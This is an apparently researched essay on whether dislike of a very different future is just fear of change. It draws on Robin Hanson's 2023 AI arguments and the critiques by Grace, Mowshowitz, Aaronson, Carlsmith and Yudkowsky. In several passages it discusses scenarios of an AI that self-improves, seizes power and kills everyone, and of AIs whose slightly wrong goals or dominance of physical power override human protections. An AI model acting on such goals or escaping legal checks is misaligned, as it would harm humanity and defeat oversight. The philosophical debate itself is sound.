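# Is caring about the long-term future just fear of change? How to tell good changes from bad

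## The question and the terms it needs

Over the centuries, people change what they care about as well as how they live, and philosophers, economists and futurists disagree about how to judge future changes of this kind. Suppose that five hundred years from now the average person is forty times richer than today and lives in good health to 180. Children grow up in groups that change every year, and a sister means no more to anyone than a former neighbour. Everyone can know what everyone else is thinking and where they are, and nobody minds. Nobody makes music any more, and people hear the surviving recordings as background noise. No government planned any of this, and the people living then are content with it.

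Many people would dislike that future. Their dislike might be a sound judgement, or it might be little more than discomfort with the unfamiliar. Robin Hanson, an economics professor who has spent four decades among futurists and their audiences, suspects that discomfort plays a large part. He writes on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that most people are vaguely optimistic about the future until someone describes a distant one in plausible detail, and that they then quickly change their minds. He is drawing on his own experience rather than a survey, though his account is easy to believe.

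The present dispute goes back to that blog post and a second essay, both from April 2023. ChatGPT had just shown the public how strange the future might be, and ten thousand people had signed a petition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, for a six-month moratorium on AI research. Hanson's post argued that human values would change greatly with or without AI. On 14 April he followed it with Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), which attributed the hostility to AI partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to "simply fear of change". He then invited people to argue with him. He had heard a rumour that when experts and professional forecasters discussed four great risks at length, AI was the only one on which their views didn't move closer together, and this matched his own impression that the two sides talk past each other. His summary of the conversations,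 Overcoming Bias' *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, lists sixteen partners, including the AI researcher Katja Grace, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, the philosopher Agnes Callard and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson writes in *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future* that the two of them were trying to describe possibilities other than AI doom.

In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz condensed the talks with Grace, Mowshowitz and Aaronson into written dialogues. He warns readers not to take the lines as direct quotations, so the dialogues give each speaker's position in Lantz's words.

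### Four complaints about one future

Someone could dislike the future with the crews and the forgotten music for at least four reasons. Changing one detail of the story at a time distinguishes them.

The plainest complaint is that the end state is bad. On this view, a life without kin, secrets or songs is a bad one, however high the income. Spreading the change over ten thousand years would not help, nor would letting every generation vote on its share of it. As Lantz paraphrases her, Grace starts from this complaint and thinks it would be bad if most of the long-term future went to value systems that produce nothing she regards as good.

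Other people mind what disappears on the way. They may accept that the crews have invented a new art at least as deep as music and still be sorry that nobody will ever sing a lullaby again. According to Lantz, when Hanson points out that laughter and love have functions, and so will probably survive in some form, people answer that they want the human versions.

Another concern is the speed of change. In Quillette, Hanson describes the fear that people now alive might live through changes that would otherwise have taken thousands of years. Speed is also Aaronson's main concern. According to Lantz, Aaronson thinks people would accept a change of 1% per generation even if it eventually added up to a very different world, and that an abrupt replacement, like an alien invasion, is far more worrying. Values don't really come in percentages, but as a rough illustration, suppose each generation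 keeps 99% of what the previous one valued and nothing lost comes back. After 100 generations (about 2,500 years), 37% is left, and after 300 generations, 5%. Someone who objects only to speed therefore has to accept the crews and the silence if they arrive late enough.

The remaining complaint is that nobody chose the crews' way of life. Hanson discusses a related complaint in Quillette, that change has served people well so far, but perhaps only by luck. On this view, if people cannot tell where change leads, they might stop it, or set up central powers strong enough to allow only the changes that most people approve. He allows that this may be worth considering. His version relies on the fear of ending up somewhere bad, but a person could agree that the crews live well and still object that humanity stumbled into living that way.

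Few people hold just one of these complaints. According to Lantz, Aaronson dislikes an abrupt takeover partly because it leaves little chance to influence whoever comes next, so some of his worry about speed is a worry about control. It matters which complaint is the main one, because the remedies differ. Slowing everything down addresses a complaint about speed but not one about the end state. A worldwide vote might satisfy people who want the change to be chosen, but it could still lead to a future without music.

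### Means, final values and drift

A final value is something a person values for its own sake. Anything else they value is a means to something. When households replaced candles with electric light, they changed their means but still wanted to see after dark. Value change here means a change in people's final values. New tools, more wealth and better knowledge do not count as value change, although they may well cause it.

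The story of the crews is ambiguous on this point. If people once valued music because it calmed babies and attracted lovers, and the crews have better ways of doing both, then giving up music changed only the means and perhaps doesn't matter much. If people valued music for itself, then the crews have lost a final value.

Grace and Mowshowitz both used this distinction against Hanson. According to Lantz, Grace is happy for her taste in food to change but would not want to lose the wish to eat food she likes. She suspects that history works the same way, and that means have changed a great deal while core desires, such as the desire to be happy, have changed little. Mowshowitz used the example of Apollo. Much ancient worship was a kind of trade, so a worshipper who learned that there was no practical reason to continue would be fine with stopping, and his deeper concerns would not change.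 Hanson replied to Grace that the ancients cared much less about happiness than people do now. In reply to Mowshowitz, he listed things that people of the past would miss in the present, including respect for elders and for the family line. He added that most people never saw their attitudes to marriage, children, war and death as a means to anything.

Neither side could settle this by asking people, because people are bad at telling which of their own values are final. Hanson told Grace, again in Lantz's words, that people do not know, for example, whether they want profits in order to be liked or want to be liked in order to make profits. Grace agreed. The definition of a final value is clear enough, but it is hard to sort actual values with it, which makes it hard to judge claims that human values have changed enormously or hardly at all.

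Value drift is value change that builds up over generations without anyone choosing or checking it, much as the vowels of a language shift without any speaker intending it. The term doesn't imply a bad outcome, since drift can lead to good values. The slow fading of duties to dead ancestors is a better example of drift than the abolition of slavery, which campaigners argued for and legislatures voted on. How much of past value change was drift is disputed. Hanson writes in Overcoming Bias that reason has had only a modest influence on past changes in human values, which would make drift, or something close to it, the normal case.

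Hanson does not treat every worry about changing values as mere fear, though readers who know only his 2023 essays may miss this. In an undated post on *Overcoming Bias*, he separates changes in tools from changes in norms and values. One person can try a new tool and others can see whether it works, so bad tools tend to die out. One person can't easily vary norms alone, and he finds it difficult to see how there could have been enough selection among them to support the fast value change of the last few centuries. He is still writing about both themes, and published "Don't Other AIs" on *Overcoming Bias* on 25 September 2026 and "Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift" four days later.

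Status quo bias means preferring an option because it is the current one, beyond what its merits warrant. A couple who stay in their flat because moving would cost them a month's pay are not biased. If somebody offered them a better flat and paid for the move, and they refused and could say only that this is where they live, they would seem biased. But they might answer that they have brought up two children in those rooms, and that this counts for something. The parties to this dispute disagree about whether a thing's being here already, with a history, can be one of its merits. The definition deliberately leaves that question open, so anyone who describes all attachment to existing things as status quo bias has taken a side.

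### Three questions that run together

What causes people to oppose a future like that of the crews is a question for psychology. Possible causes include fear of change, loyalty to one's own kind, lack of information, and an accurate sense that something would be lost.

Whether the opposition is justified is a moral question, and knowing what causes the opposition does not settle it. A man who was bitten by a dog as a child may fear every dog he meets, and the dog in front of him may still be dangerous. Knowing where his fear came from gives other people a reason to trust it less as a warning, but not to think the dog is safe. Anyone who judges the opposition by its cause has to add the premise that feelings with this origin are unreliable in cases of this sort.

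Hanson does supply such a premise. He argues in Overcoming Bias that evolution gave people a loyalty to certain groups, that they over-extend it into a general rule of siding against whatever seems most different, and that the evolutionary reason for the loyalty does not apply when a civilisation expands into new territory. He concludes that embracing the feeling is a mistake. Aaronson would not accept this step. In Lantz's version of their talk, he says that only moral reasoning, not evolution, can establish which partialities people ought to have. A partiality is a habit of favouring one's own side along some line of difference, such as nation or species. Hanson answers that the evolutionary account could itself be a moral reason. Much of the wider quarrel depends on this disagreement, which people leave unaddressed when they treat "you are just afraid of change" as a complete argument.

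People might also doubt that anyone can coherently hold values about the far future. One reason is that they will be long dead and will never know how things turned out. Hanson has a different reason, which Lantz reports from the conversation with Grace. An observer can infer a person's values from their choices, but only clearly for options close to the ones they took, and no one has faced a choice close to a world without families or music. Hanson told Mowshowitz that he finds it very hard to judge how bad a future would have to be before he regretted it.

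If the doubt is sound, it applies to Hanson as well as his opponents, because it would remove the grounds for welcoming the crews as well as for disliking them. According to Lantz, Hanson told Grace that he would rather see civilisation spread across the galaxies with very weird descendants than stay in one solar system, keep its descendants under control and slowly decay. A person who rejects all values about the far future has to give up that preference too.

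### Four positions

Most of what people have said in the dispute belongs to one of four positions.

- The fear-of-change argument is that opposition to a very different future comes from dislike of change and so deserves little weight.
- On the endpoint view, a change is good or bad according to the state it starts from, the state it ends in and the cost of getting there.
- Value conservatism, which the philosopher G. A. Cohen defended, is the view that there is reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when something better could replace it.
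- On the process view, people should judge a value change by how it came about, for example by argument, selection, accident or manipulation.

Suppose the crews really do have an art better than music, and the change did little harm. Someone who holds the endpoint view then has no reason to object to the loss of music. A conservative of Cohen's kind still does, and a defender of the process view will want to know how people came to stop listening to it.

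## The argument that opposition to a very different future is fear of change

Hanson made his argument during a public dispute about AI, but none of its three starting assumptions is about AI. The argument has the following steps.

1. Humans are culturally very plastic. Anthropologists have shown in detail how differently groups of people can live.
2. Over the last 100,000 years cultures have changed greatly, at rates that roughly tracked technological and economic change.
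3. Those rates will probably rise more than fiftyfold within the next century or so.
4. So people's descendants will probably soon differ greatly from them in values, beliefs and behaviour, whether or not anyone builds advanced AI.
5. Most people who dread AIs with alien values worry far less about human descendants with alien values, and they can't explain much about why.
6. So what they mostly fear is the future in general, and AI is the part of it they happen to have glimpsed.

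Such opposition deserves little weight only if this kind of fear is also a bad guide. Hanson thinks it is, because people with the same fear would have stopped most of the changes now called progress if they had been given a vote.

In the AI debate, a system is called aligned when its goals match its makers' goals. Hanson argues that humanity's descendants were never going to be aligned in that sense. He compares this default future with the story that most worries his readers, in which a single AI suddenly improves itself, conquers everything and kills everyone to achieve its own goals. He finds three main differences. The successors in the story come from metal and mathematics instead of sex and parenting. The change happens faster, implausibly so in his view. And a lone conqueror is less likely than a whole society to respect the property of the people it has made obsolete. He admits that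 even without AI, older people could not count on a peaceful retirement if culture came to change as much in a decade as it now does in a thousand years. His list omits the most obvious difference, that everyone is killed only in the AI story.

### How much change one lifetime could hold

Hanson gave the growth figures behind his argument in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He estimates that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering. Farming cut the doubling time to about 900 years, and industry cut the doubling time of world output to about 15 years. That means growth sped up about 250-fold with farming and about 60-fold with industry. If a third transition followed the same pattern, he writes, the economy would soon double in a week to a month. But his multipliers imply a longer doubling time of about three weeks (15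 years divided by 250) to three months (15 years divided by 60).

The table applies these figures to a life of 80 years. The last row uses the fiftyfold rise from the 2023 argument.

| Era | Doubling time | Doublings in 80 years | Growth in 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 250,000 years | 0.0003 | 0.02% |
| Farming | 900 years | 0.09 | 6% |
| Industry | 15 years | 5.3 | 40-fold |
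| Fifty times today's pace | 3.6 months | 267 | about 10^80-fold |

Growth at the pace in the last row would have to stop long before anyone born into it grew old, because the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. But Hanson's argument doesn't need it to last that long. By his count, the economy had doubled 26 times when he wrote (nine times under hunting, seven under farming and ten under industry), and at fifty times today's pace, 26 doublings take less than eight years. If culture changed as fast as the economy grew, a child could see as much change by the age of eight as humanity has seen in its whole history.

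It is doubtful that culture would keep pace. Applied to the past, the same conversion equates an 80-year life today with 4,800 years of the farming era. If culture had kept pace, someone born in 1946 would have lived through as much cultural change as occurred between 3000 BC and 1800. That may be roughly right for the position of women or the share of people who work the land, but it looks much too high for religion, since Buddhism, Christianity and Islam all began in the earlier period. Hanson claims only a rough match, which is enough to suggest that values will change a great deal but not to estimate how much.

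Economists also disagree about whether a great speed-up is coming. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. Leaving out depreciation and random shocks, its core is

growth rate = s × y^B

where y is world output, s is a constant and B measures how strongly the size of the economy feeds its growth. If B is zero, growth is steady. Roodman puts B at 0.55, which means that each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%. Output that follows this rule reaches infinity on a finite date, and his median date is 2047. He doesn't expect infinity. He concludes that output may yet rise enormously or collapse, and that the world economy is probably less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. Hanson's model has a different shape. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth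 As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes a few long periods of steady growth, each much faster than the one before.

Curves of this sort have misled people before. Roodman recounts that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted one to world population, and their curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth has instead slowed, to about 1% a year by 2020, when the United Nations expected it to fall further.

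Forecasters who start from present conditions expect far less than a fiftyfold rise. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI experts, successful forecasters and the public. The median forecast in each group was that the US economy would grow by 2.5% a year, which would double it in 28 years. They also asked about a scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms all humans at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. Even then, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% in 2050, with an 80% range from 1% to 7%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey. Economists cited shortages of energy and chips, ageing populations, and the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about what very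 capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast AI will improve, so rapid progress in AI would not by itself persuade the sceptics.

If the sceptics are right, Hanson's argument is weakened less than it might seem, because descendants would still become strange, only later. People alive today would not have to compete with them, which would greatly weaken the complaint about speed but not the complaint that the end state is bad.

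### Votes against the future

Hanson thinks disbelief usually protects progress. When people dislike a detailed picture of the future, they dismiss it as science fiction and carry on. ChatGPT made one strange future hard to dismiss, and he considers such moments of clarity dangerous because the world may vote to stop this change, then the next one, until progress stops. In *Partiality*, an episode of Minds Almost Meeting, his podcast with Callard, he says that people who could see how much might change "might just want to veto change".

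He thinks most earlier generations would have done the same. This is a guess, since no one can hold that vote now. In Lantz's version of their talk, Mowshowitz disagrees, saying an average person from the ancient world would get over the shock, see a lot of good in longer lives, less disease and better houses, and on reflection accept most modern attitudes too. But he agrees that most people shown the world of a billion years from now would at first recoil.

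Hanson accepts that people might come to approve of most strange futures if they had time to adapt. If so, their first reaction is a poor guide to whether a future is good. But their later approval isn't a good guide either, since people also get used to things that are bad for them. When Mowshowitz asked Hanson whether he was confident that the objectors were wrong, Hanson said that he wanted to bet against them, which was not quite the same as feeling confident.

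His main example of an actual vote is nuclear power. He argues that around the 1970s the public saw a nuclear future unusually vividly and basically voted no. He told Grace that the world could otherwise be using ten times as much energy. Aaronson agrees about this case, and thinks in hindsight that stopping nuclear power endangered the human race.

The harm does look very large. In *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, the economists Makarin and Qian used the 1986 accident as a natural experiment to study how it affected nuclear building. They estimate that dirtier air from the slowdown in building led to the loss of about 318 million expected years of life worldwide, 141 million of them in the United States. Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* reports their estimate that 389 fewer plants were built over 38 years, almost entirely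 because of reduced building in democracies.

More recently, Germany shut down about half of its nuclear capacity after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, found that coal plants replaced most of the lost output. Coal is more dangerous than nuclear power. A National Research Council study, cited in Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*, found that using coal plants instead of America's 104 reactors in 2005 would have caused thousands of extra early deaths a year.

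It is much less clear that fear of change was to blame. The slowdown that Makarin and Qian measured followed a real accident, so it was a reaction to a disaster rather than to a vivid description of the future. They also found a sharper slowdown in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves, which they take as evidence that energy companies captured policy. The refusal has not proved permanent either. In March 2026 Gallup found that 46% of Americans wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, the highest share it had recorded, although most still opposed a plant in their own area.

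Nuclear power is also an awkward example for an argument about values, because a reactor is only a means to an end. The people who lost years of life to coal smoke wanted those years, so refusing nuclear power was a mistake by their own standards, and life-years are a fair measure of it. Refusing a change in final values has no such measure, because the people who refused it and the people who would have lived with it would disagree about what to count.

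### Loyalties that help a lineage to spread

Hanson also attributes the hostility to people taking sides. He tells Callard that many of those who worry about AI "basically just want to be partial toward humans". He doesn't object to partiality as such, because evolution, whether genetic or cultural, could not work if every creature promoted all the others as much as its own kind. He asks which partialities make evolutionary sense.

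Hanson's test, as Lantz reports it, is whether favouring a side spreads a person's own genes or memes (ideas and habits that people copy from one another). Favouring one's family, region or race does, because people in these groups share more of one's genes and memes than people in general do. Hanson calls these groups fertile factions. Favouring one's own generation at the expense of later ones is infertile, because nothing builds up over time.

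He gives the example of Earth people against space people. Nobody lives in space yet, so the Earth side could win today by forbidding anyone to leave, which its supporters might justify by arguing that emigrants would grow rich and come to dominate the solar system. But since everyone's genes are already on Earth, a ban would not raise anyone's share of the gene pool, and it would give up all the descendants who could have lived elsewhere.

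Hanson thinks siding with biological minds against artificial ones is the same mistake. Artificial minds could inherit human memes, including large choices such as democracy over autocracy, and could carry on arguments people have had since Plato and Aristotle. People who disown them lose allies. He expects a creature loyal to its lineage to win out over one loyal to its present form.

The analogy is weakest on inheritance. Emigrants to Mars would take their genes with them automatically. As Mowshowitz objects, artificial minds will never have human genes, and nobody knows how to ensure they keep human memes. If they keep few, loyalty to biological minds is fertile by Hanson's own test. Hanson answers that AIs built by humans will at least be more like humans than AIs built by aliens. He adds that some legacies of history, such as the sites of cities and the choice of languages, persist because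 so much else has grown up around them. Mowshowitz takes this as a good reason to think about which legacies to lock in, but Hanson warns that locking them in too early can stunt growth in other directions.

Aaronson objects to the test itself, arguing that evolution cannot settle which partialities people should have, and Hanson's own list supports him. Loyalty to one's race counts as fertile, yet modern societies try hard to suppress it, as Hanson points out. Few people think those societies are wrong to do so. If being fertile doesn't make racial loyalty acceptable, it is hard to see why being infertile should make loyalty to one's own kind of mind unacceptable.

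Hanson claims only that when people are unsure what they want, a theory that predicts they would want something gives them some reason to endorse that thing. A moral argument could easily outweigh that reason. Aaronson also distinguishes believing that one's group is better and should dominate from wanting it to survive. He expects far more people, including moral philosophers, to accept the wish for survival, and the people most afraid of AI say that survival is at stake.

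In discussion with Callard, Hanson argues instead from what people would have to give up. In the United States, he says, citizens have so much say over building projects that everything takes longer and costs more. People who care about participation may like this, but it leaves everyone with less to spend on other things they care about, such as cheaper housing or solar power. He thinks giving up AI for the sake of specifically human love and laughter would have the same effect on a far larger scale.

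Callard doubts that people want capacity in general. She thinks they want resources because they already care about particular things, and a person who lost enough of those things might have no use for the resources. These attachments also help drive people to innovate, she adds, so a world without them would not produce the changes Hanson hopes for. She also noticed an inconsistency in Hanson's view. He is calm about the loss of human laughter because he expects some form of laughter to survive, but people who eliminate a rival way of doing things could be just as calm about what they destroy. Hanson replied that some losses leave everyone with less of everything else. That is a fair answer if such different goods can be added up, but Callard denies that they can.

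### An expanding civilisation or a quiet one

Hanson fears that humanity will see where growth leads, agree worldwide to prevent it, and become what he calls a quiet civilisation, one that never leaves its solar system. In Lantz's account, people can decide together which changes to allow only until colonists leave for another star. The colonists' descendants would fill the nearest million galaxies over at least the next billion years and eventually meet other expanding civilisations. Hanson prefers that future, even if those descendants are weird.

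He argues partly from fairness. Parents raise children to resemble them but let them choose some things for themselves, and he thinks a civilisation owes its descendants similar freedom. He also doubts that waiting would help. He believes people in 1960 would have learned little by trying to settle what all future computers should be like, or by thinking for twenty years before building any, because a lot of knowledge comes only from making things. Controlling everyone's descendants would also require some form of world government, which he considers enormously dangerous. Mowshowitz broadly agrees about the danger, but would accept it to avoid an AI that destroyed everything good.

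Hanson also has a standard for judging what eventually fills the galaxies, though a much looser one than Grace's. He told Mowshowitz that a vast uniformity would disappoint him, because the universe already looks like that and he hopes for something more complex.

Lantz suggests that people who fear AI could answer Hanson by saying that they are worried about catastrophes, not drift. He defines a catastrophe as a state that a civilisation can fall into and never leave. Examples would be a universe that a single-minded machine has converted to its own purposes and Hanson's controlled, slowly decaying solar system. On this reading both sides fear getting stuck, so calling either side fearful doesn't show which is mistaken.

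### The charge of "othering" the AIs

To "other" a group is to mark it out as dangerously different and close ranks against it. Hanson has written that his best single explanation for why people disagree about AI risk is that "some of us 'other' the AIs more". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, reconstructs the charge as an argument:

1. People who worry about AI are much more afraid of future AIs than of future humans. They think AIs are more likely to kill everyone, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and more likely to have values that would leave the future nearly worthless.
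2. Neither belief is true.
3. So the extra fear is an arbitrary preference for one's own group.

This version is fairer to the worriers than simply calling them afraid, because it credits them with beliefs that could be true. Carlsmith says the argument depends entirely on whether those beliefs are false. He also notes that the people most worried about AI are generally willing to care about the welfare of digital minds and have no particular objection to silicon.

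Carlsmith adds that some differences do justify fear. If Bob is different because he likes to murder people, his neighbours are right to keep him away from power and from their children. People have often mistaken harmless differences for dangerous ones, and he thinks this calls for great wariness. But "liberal tolerance has never been a blank check", and any ethics has to draw lines somewhere, if only to explain why a person may own a laptop but not a slave. Hanson therefore has to show that the difference between AIs and humans is harmless, not just that the worriers treat AIs as different.

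One reason he gives, in Quillette, is that companies will design AIs to fill jobs shaped for humans, so AIs will think and act roughly as humans do. Most mistakes will also hurt the companies and their customers, which gives them reason to test for bad behaviour. He thinks people refrain from seizing one another's property mainly because they fear punishment and disapproval, and worry that if they start one violent grab, they may be the target of the next. AIs could face the same threats. They also wouldn't necessarily band together. In IEEE Spectrum, he points out that nobody expects short people to conspire to murder the tall, because the two groups trade, make friends and marry.

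Carlsmith thinks this part of the case needs more argument. An AI trained to fit into the human economy may behave usefully without having very humanlike values. Laws that protect humans may also stop working once AIs hold most of the physical power. Hanson's comparison with short and tall people assumes that neither group could easily do without the other, which is one of the points in dispute.

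Aaronson raised a similar doubt about the law. Hanson had argued that someone who moves to a foreign country should care more about its legal system than its values, and that law and competition keep large corporations in line. Aaronson replied that corporations consist of people whom others can blame. He added that a Jewish person thinking of moving back to Europe in the 1930s would have been unwise to look only at the laws then in force. Hanson answered that AIs could also be held to account, and that there are many known ways to do this, though nobody has yet chosen among them.

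Carlsmith is more interested in the other half of Hanson's case, that future humans will be stranger than the worriers suppose. He suspects that Hanson exaggerates how far people of the past would, on reflection, reject present values. But suppose that human values would drift, even without AI, until they produced a world that was worthless by today's values. Someone who judges futures by what they contain would then have a reason to steer human descendants as well as AIs, which is close to the opposite of what Hanson recommends. Carlsmith is uncomfortable with that much control, and he credits Hanson with noticing a real problem. Still, the comparison with human descendants can reassure only those who already think that strange human descendants would be acceptable.

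## The view that a change is judged by what it starts from and where it ends

Grace's complaint, that the future might contain nothing she regards as good, is about a destination. She would object just as much if the world had always been that way. The endpoint view treats every change like this. Pick a standard, V, that gives each state of the world a score. Call the starting state A, the final state B, and the cost of getting from one to the other C. Then

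worth of the change = V(B) − V(A) − C

The two scores cover everything good and bad in each state over the same period, say a century. C covers what people suffer or give up in getting from A to B, such as deaths, grief and years of retraining. V has to be the same standard for both states. If someone scored A by today's values and B by the values of the people living in B, almost any change might look good, since most people approve of how they live.

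The formula has no term for how much A and B differ, so the size of a change doesn't make it good or bad. The scores in this table are invented.

| Change | Effect on daily life | V(A) | V(B) | C | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A country abolishes slavery | Very large | 40 | 75 | 15 | +20 |
| Hospitals switch to a drug that wipes out the memory of pain during surgery, but not the pain | Almost none | 75 | 70 | 0 | −5 |
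| A country adopts a more widely spoken language over three generations | Large | 75 | 81 | 2 | +4 |
| The same country does it in ten years, by punishing children who speak the old language | Large | 75 | 81 | 15 | −9 |

The hospitals' new drug is a bad change because people are in agony on the operating table. Yet nobody would be afraid of it, since patients would wake up and report that all had gone well.

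The language example shows where Aaronson's worry about speed fits in the formula. Haste is bad only if it raises C. But C is a one-time harm, while the benefits of B may continue for a very long time, so over a long enough future the formula could justify almost anything done during the change. If the comparison covers ten centuries instead of one, the gain from the new language is 60 instead of 6, and even the brutal version comes out at +45.

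Someone who holds the endpoint view can avoid this by using the formula only to judge how good a change is, and adding separate rules about what people may do to bring it about. The philosopher William MacAskill (2025) takes roughly this line in *Better Futures*, a series of essays on how to improve the long-term future. He is interested in good outcomes but doesn't claim that people should maximise the good whatever the means.

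### Welcoming one change and refusing another

Suppose V gives a high score to free people living lives they enjoy. A country without slavery then scores far higher than the same country with it. In Lantz's account, Grace described to Hanson a world where a number in a ledger keeps growing and nobody is there to experience anything. That world scores zero. Someone who welcomes the end of slavery and rejects the ledger world is therefore consistent, because they judge both changes by the same standard.

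Hanson could answer that past changes shaped the standard we judge them by, so naturally we approve of them. That raises the question of whose standard V should be, which the formula can't settle. But many people judge the present harshly by present-day standards. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from the same series, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that many religious believers, environmentalists and socialists think the world is deeply flawed. They themselves think the misery of tens of billions of farmed animals a year may be enough to make the world no better overall than it was centuries ago. Someone who scores A that low could hold the endpoint view and want enormous changes.

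Someone can object that B is worse than the present or, much more strongly, that B is worse than nothing. Hanson has heard the stronger objection from readers of his book *The Age of Em*, which describes a society of robots descended from humans. In Minds Almost Meeting's *Future Generations*, he tells Callard that some of them said they would rather everything ended if this was coming.

Hanson finds that reaction too quick, but he accepts that there is a line somewhere. He asks Callard to imagine a family that has run a grocery for ten generations and disowns its children for going into software. That seems petty. If the children became Nazis, the parents might well reject them. When Mowshowitz asked when he would wish that humanity had never built AI, Hanson said, in Lantz's paraphrase, that he would wish this if he would rather people had lived some more years and then gone extinct. This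 is an endpoint test that compares B with extinction instead of with the present.

### Why undirected changes might usually be bad

The formula doesn't imply that large changes are bad on average. That conclusion requires a further claim about which futures are likely. According to Lantz, Mowshowitz made such a claim in passing when he said that most of the possible ways of rearranging atoms are bad, and that he therefore had some sympathy with people in the past who might have opposed any change.

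Mowshowitz doesn't seem to dislike values just for being foreign. He told Hanson that he would be mostly fine with a civilisation that filled the galaxy and had the values of China in 2000 BC. Hanson asked whether most random futures should have positive value if most random pasts do. Mowshowitz thought not, because he thinks past societies were decent because of particular features of biological humans, which a random future might lack.

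The best-known argument for this kind of pessimism is *Value is Fragile* (2009) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals inherited reliably and in detail from human morals and "metamorals", the standards people use when they revise their morals. He gives three examples of minds that have nearly everything humans value but lack one thing.

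- A mind without boredom finds the single best experience and replays it until the end of time.
- A mind that wants the feelings people enjoy, but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, feels that it has made discoveries and helped friends, and has done neither.
- A mind that doesn't value experience makes real discoveries, but there is nobody to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't sure that such a mind is possible.

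He concludes that value is fragile as well as complicated: "A single blow and all value shatters." He adds that only some blows would do this.

His idea of a successful future is a galaxy of beings who look nothing like humans, enjoy things he can't imagine and lead lives he could never understand. But he thinks such a future won't appear unless something wants it and works for it. People can improve by abandoning an old moral rule, but they do so because they judge the new rule to be better by some higher standard. If that standard goes too, he expects "moral noise". His usual example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns everything within reach into them.

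*An even deeper atheism* sets out the closest thing Carlsmith has found to a formal argument that a slightly wrong goal leads somewhere worthless instead of somewhere slightly worse. The argument is called extremal Goodhart. Suppose V is the true standard and W is a slightly wrong one. They mostly agree about familiar options, but a powerful optimiser looks far beyond those for whatever scores highest on W, and the agreement breaks down among the unfamiliar options. A top score on W is then no evidence about how an option scores on V, so the optimiser's choice is, on average, as good as a random one. For example, sweeter strawberries are usually better, but someone who searched the whole world for the sweetest food would come back with artificial sweetener.

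Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is airtight, because its defenders need to say much more about when and why the agreement breaks down. He also cites Grace's objection that Yudkowsky's three minds are "slightly different" in very particular ways, since each lacks a whole dimension of value. They don't show what would happen to a mind that had every dimension but weighed a few slightly wrongly.

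This argument also fits value drift poorly, because extremal Goodhart requires something that pursues one goal extremely hard. In a society like the crews', which gave up music without anyone planning it, many people pursue different things and get in one another's way. Their values might still become terrible, but this argument gives no reason to expect it.

### Twenty features

A small calculation shows how much the pessimism depends on its assumptions. Suppose a good world needs 20 features, such as friendship, curiosity, privacy and the capacity for joy. Each has a 90% chance of surviving some long period, and whether one survives doesn't affect whether the others do. On average 18 of the 20 survive, but the chance that all 20 survive is about 12% (0.9^20). After a second such period, it falls to about 1.5%.

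| Assumption | Chance that every vital feature survives |
|---|---|
| All 20 are vital and independent, at 90% each | 12% |
| Only five of the 20 are vital | 59% |
| All 20 are vital, in four groups of five that survive or vanish together | 66% |
| Each feature has a 99% chance instead of 90% | 82% |
| All 20 survive or vanish together | 90% |

Yudkowsky says only that there is more than one feature whose loss would be fatal, so the row with five vital features may be closer to his view than the row with twenty.

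The answer also depends on how much value each missing feature removes. If each one removes a twentieth of the world's value, the world keeps 90% of its value on average. If each one halves what is left, the average is 36%, and if any one destroys everything, it is 12%. So people who agree about how values will change could still disagree about whether to dread the result.

Nobody knows the real numbers. Aaronson made a more general version of this complaint to Hanson. According to Lantz, Hanson had described people who imagine human values on a random walk through a huge space of possible values, of which they like only a small part. Aaronson said he didn't know what it means to pick a random point in that space. He thought the practical question was which values the AIs that people are likely to build will have. His objection applies equally to Mowshowitz's atoms. Most arrangements of atoms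 are worthless, but most are also dust or gas, which are not likely results of a social change such as a new view of marriage.

### How far functions protect what people value

Hanson's own reply is that values don't change at random. When Aaronson suggested that the golden rule may be about as hard to vary as arithmetic, Hanson told him that laughter, anger, love, law, markets and language exist because they are useful, which is a reason to expect some version of each to last.

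If Hanson is right, the twenty features aren't independent. Trade needs trust, trust needs some way of punishing cheats, and all of them need language, so a society that keeps one has a strong reason to keep the others. That moves the calculation closer to the one with groups of five. Useful features may also each have a much better than 90% chance of being kept. This seems right to me for law, markets and language, or at least much more plausible than independence.

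Yudkowsky had already considered the reply in the case of boredom, where people might argue that a dislike of repetition is useful, so any mind without one would fail and disappear. He answers that most minds with a fixed goal would explore only as much as was efficient, then spend nearly all their time on the best option they had found. Someone new to a city does something similar with restaurants, except that humans still want a change after they have found the best one. Hanson told Mowshowitz that work requires a great deal of play, because people have to experiment. Both can be right, because the need to explore would protect some curiosity while there was something useful left to find, but not the wish for novelty for its own sake, which people value as more than a means.

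A function can also disappear. For example, Hanson thinks that farming societies came to prize hierarchy and obedience because their circumstances demanded it, and that people have partly returned to the values of foragers as wealth has relaxed those demands. Most readers will welcome that change, but they could lose features they value in the same way. The computer scientist David Duvenaud, in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, says that states granted people freedom and property because states needed people, and that this need is about to change. If he is right, freedom has lasted because it served a function, as Hanson would expect, but that function may soon disappear.

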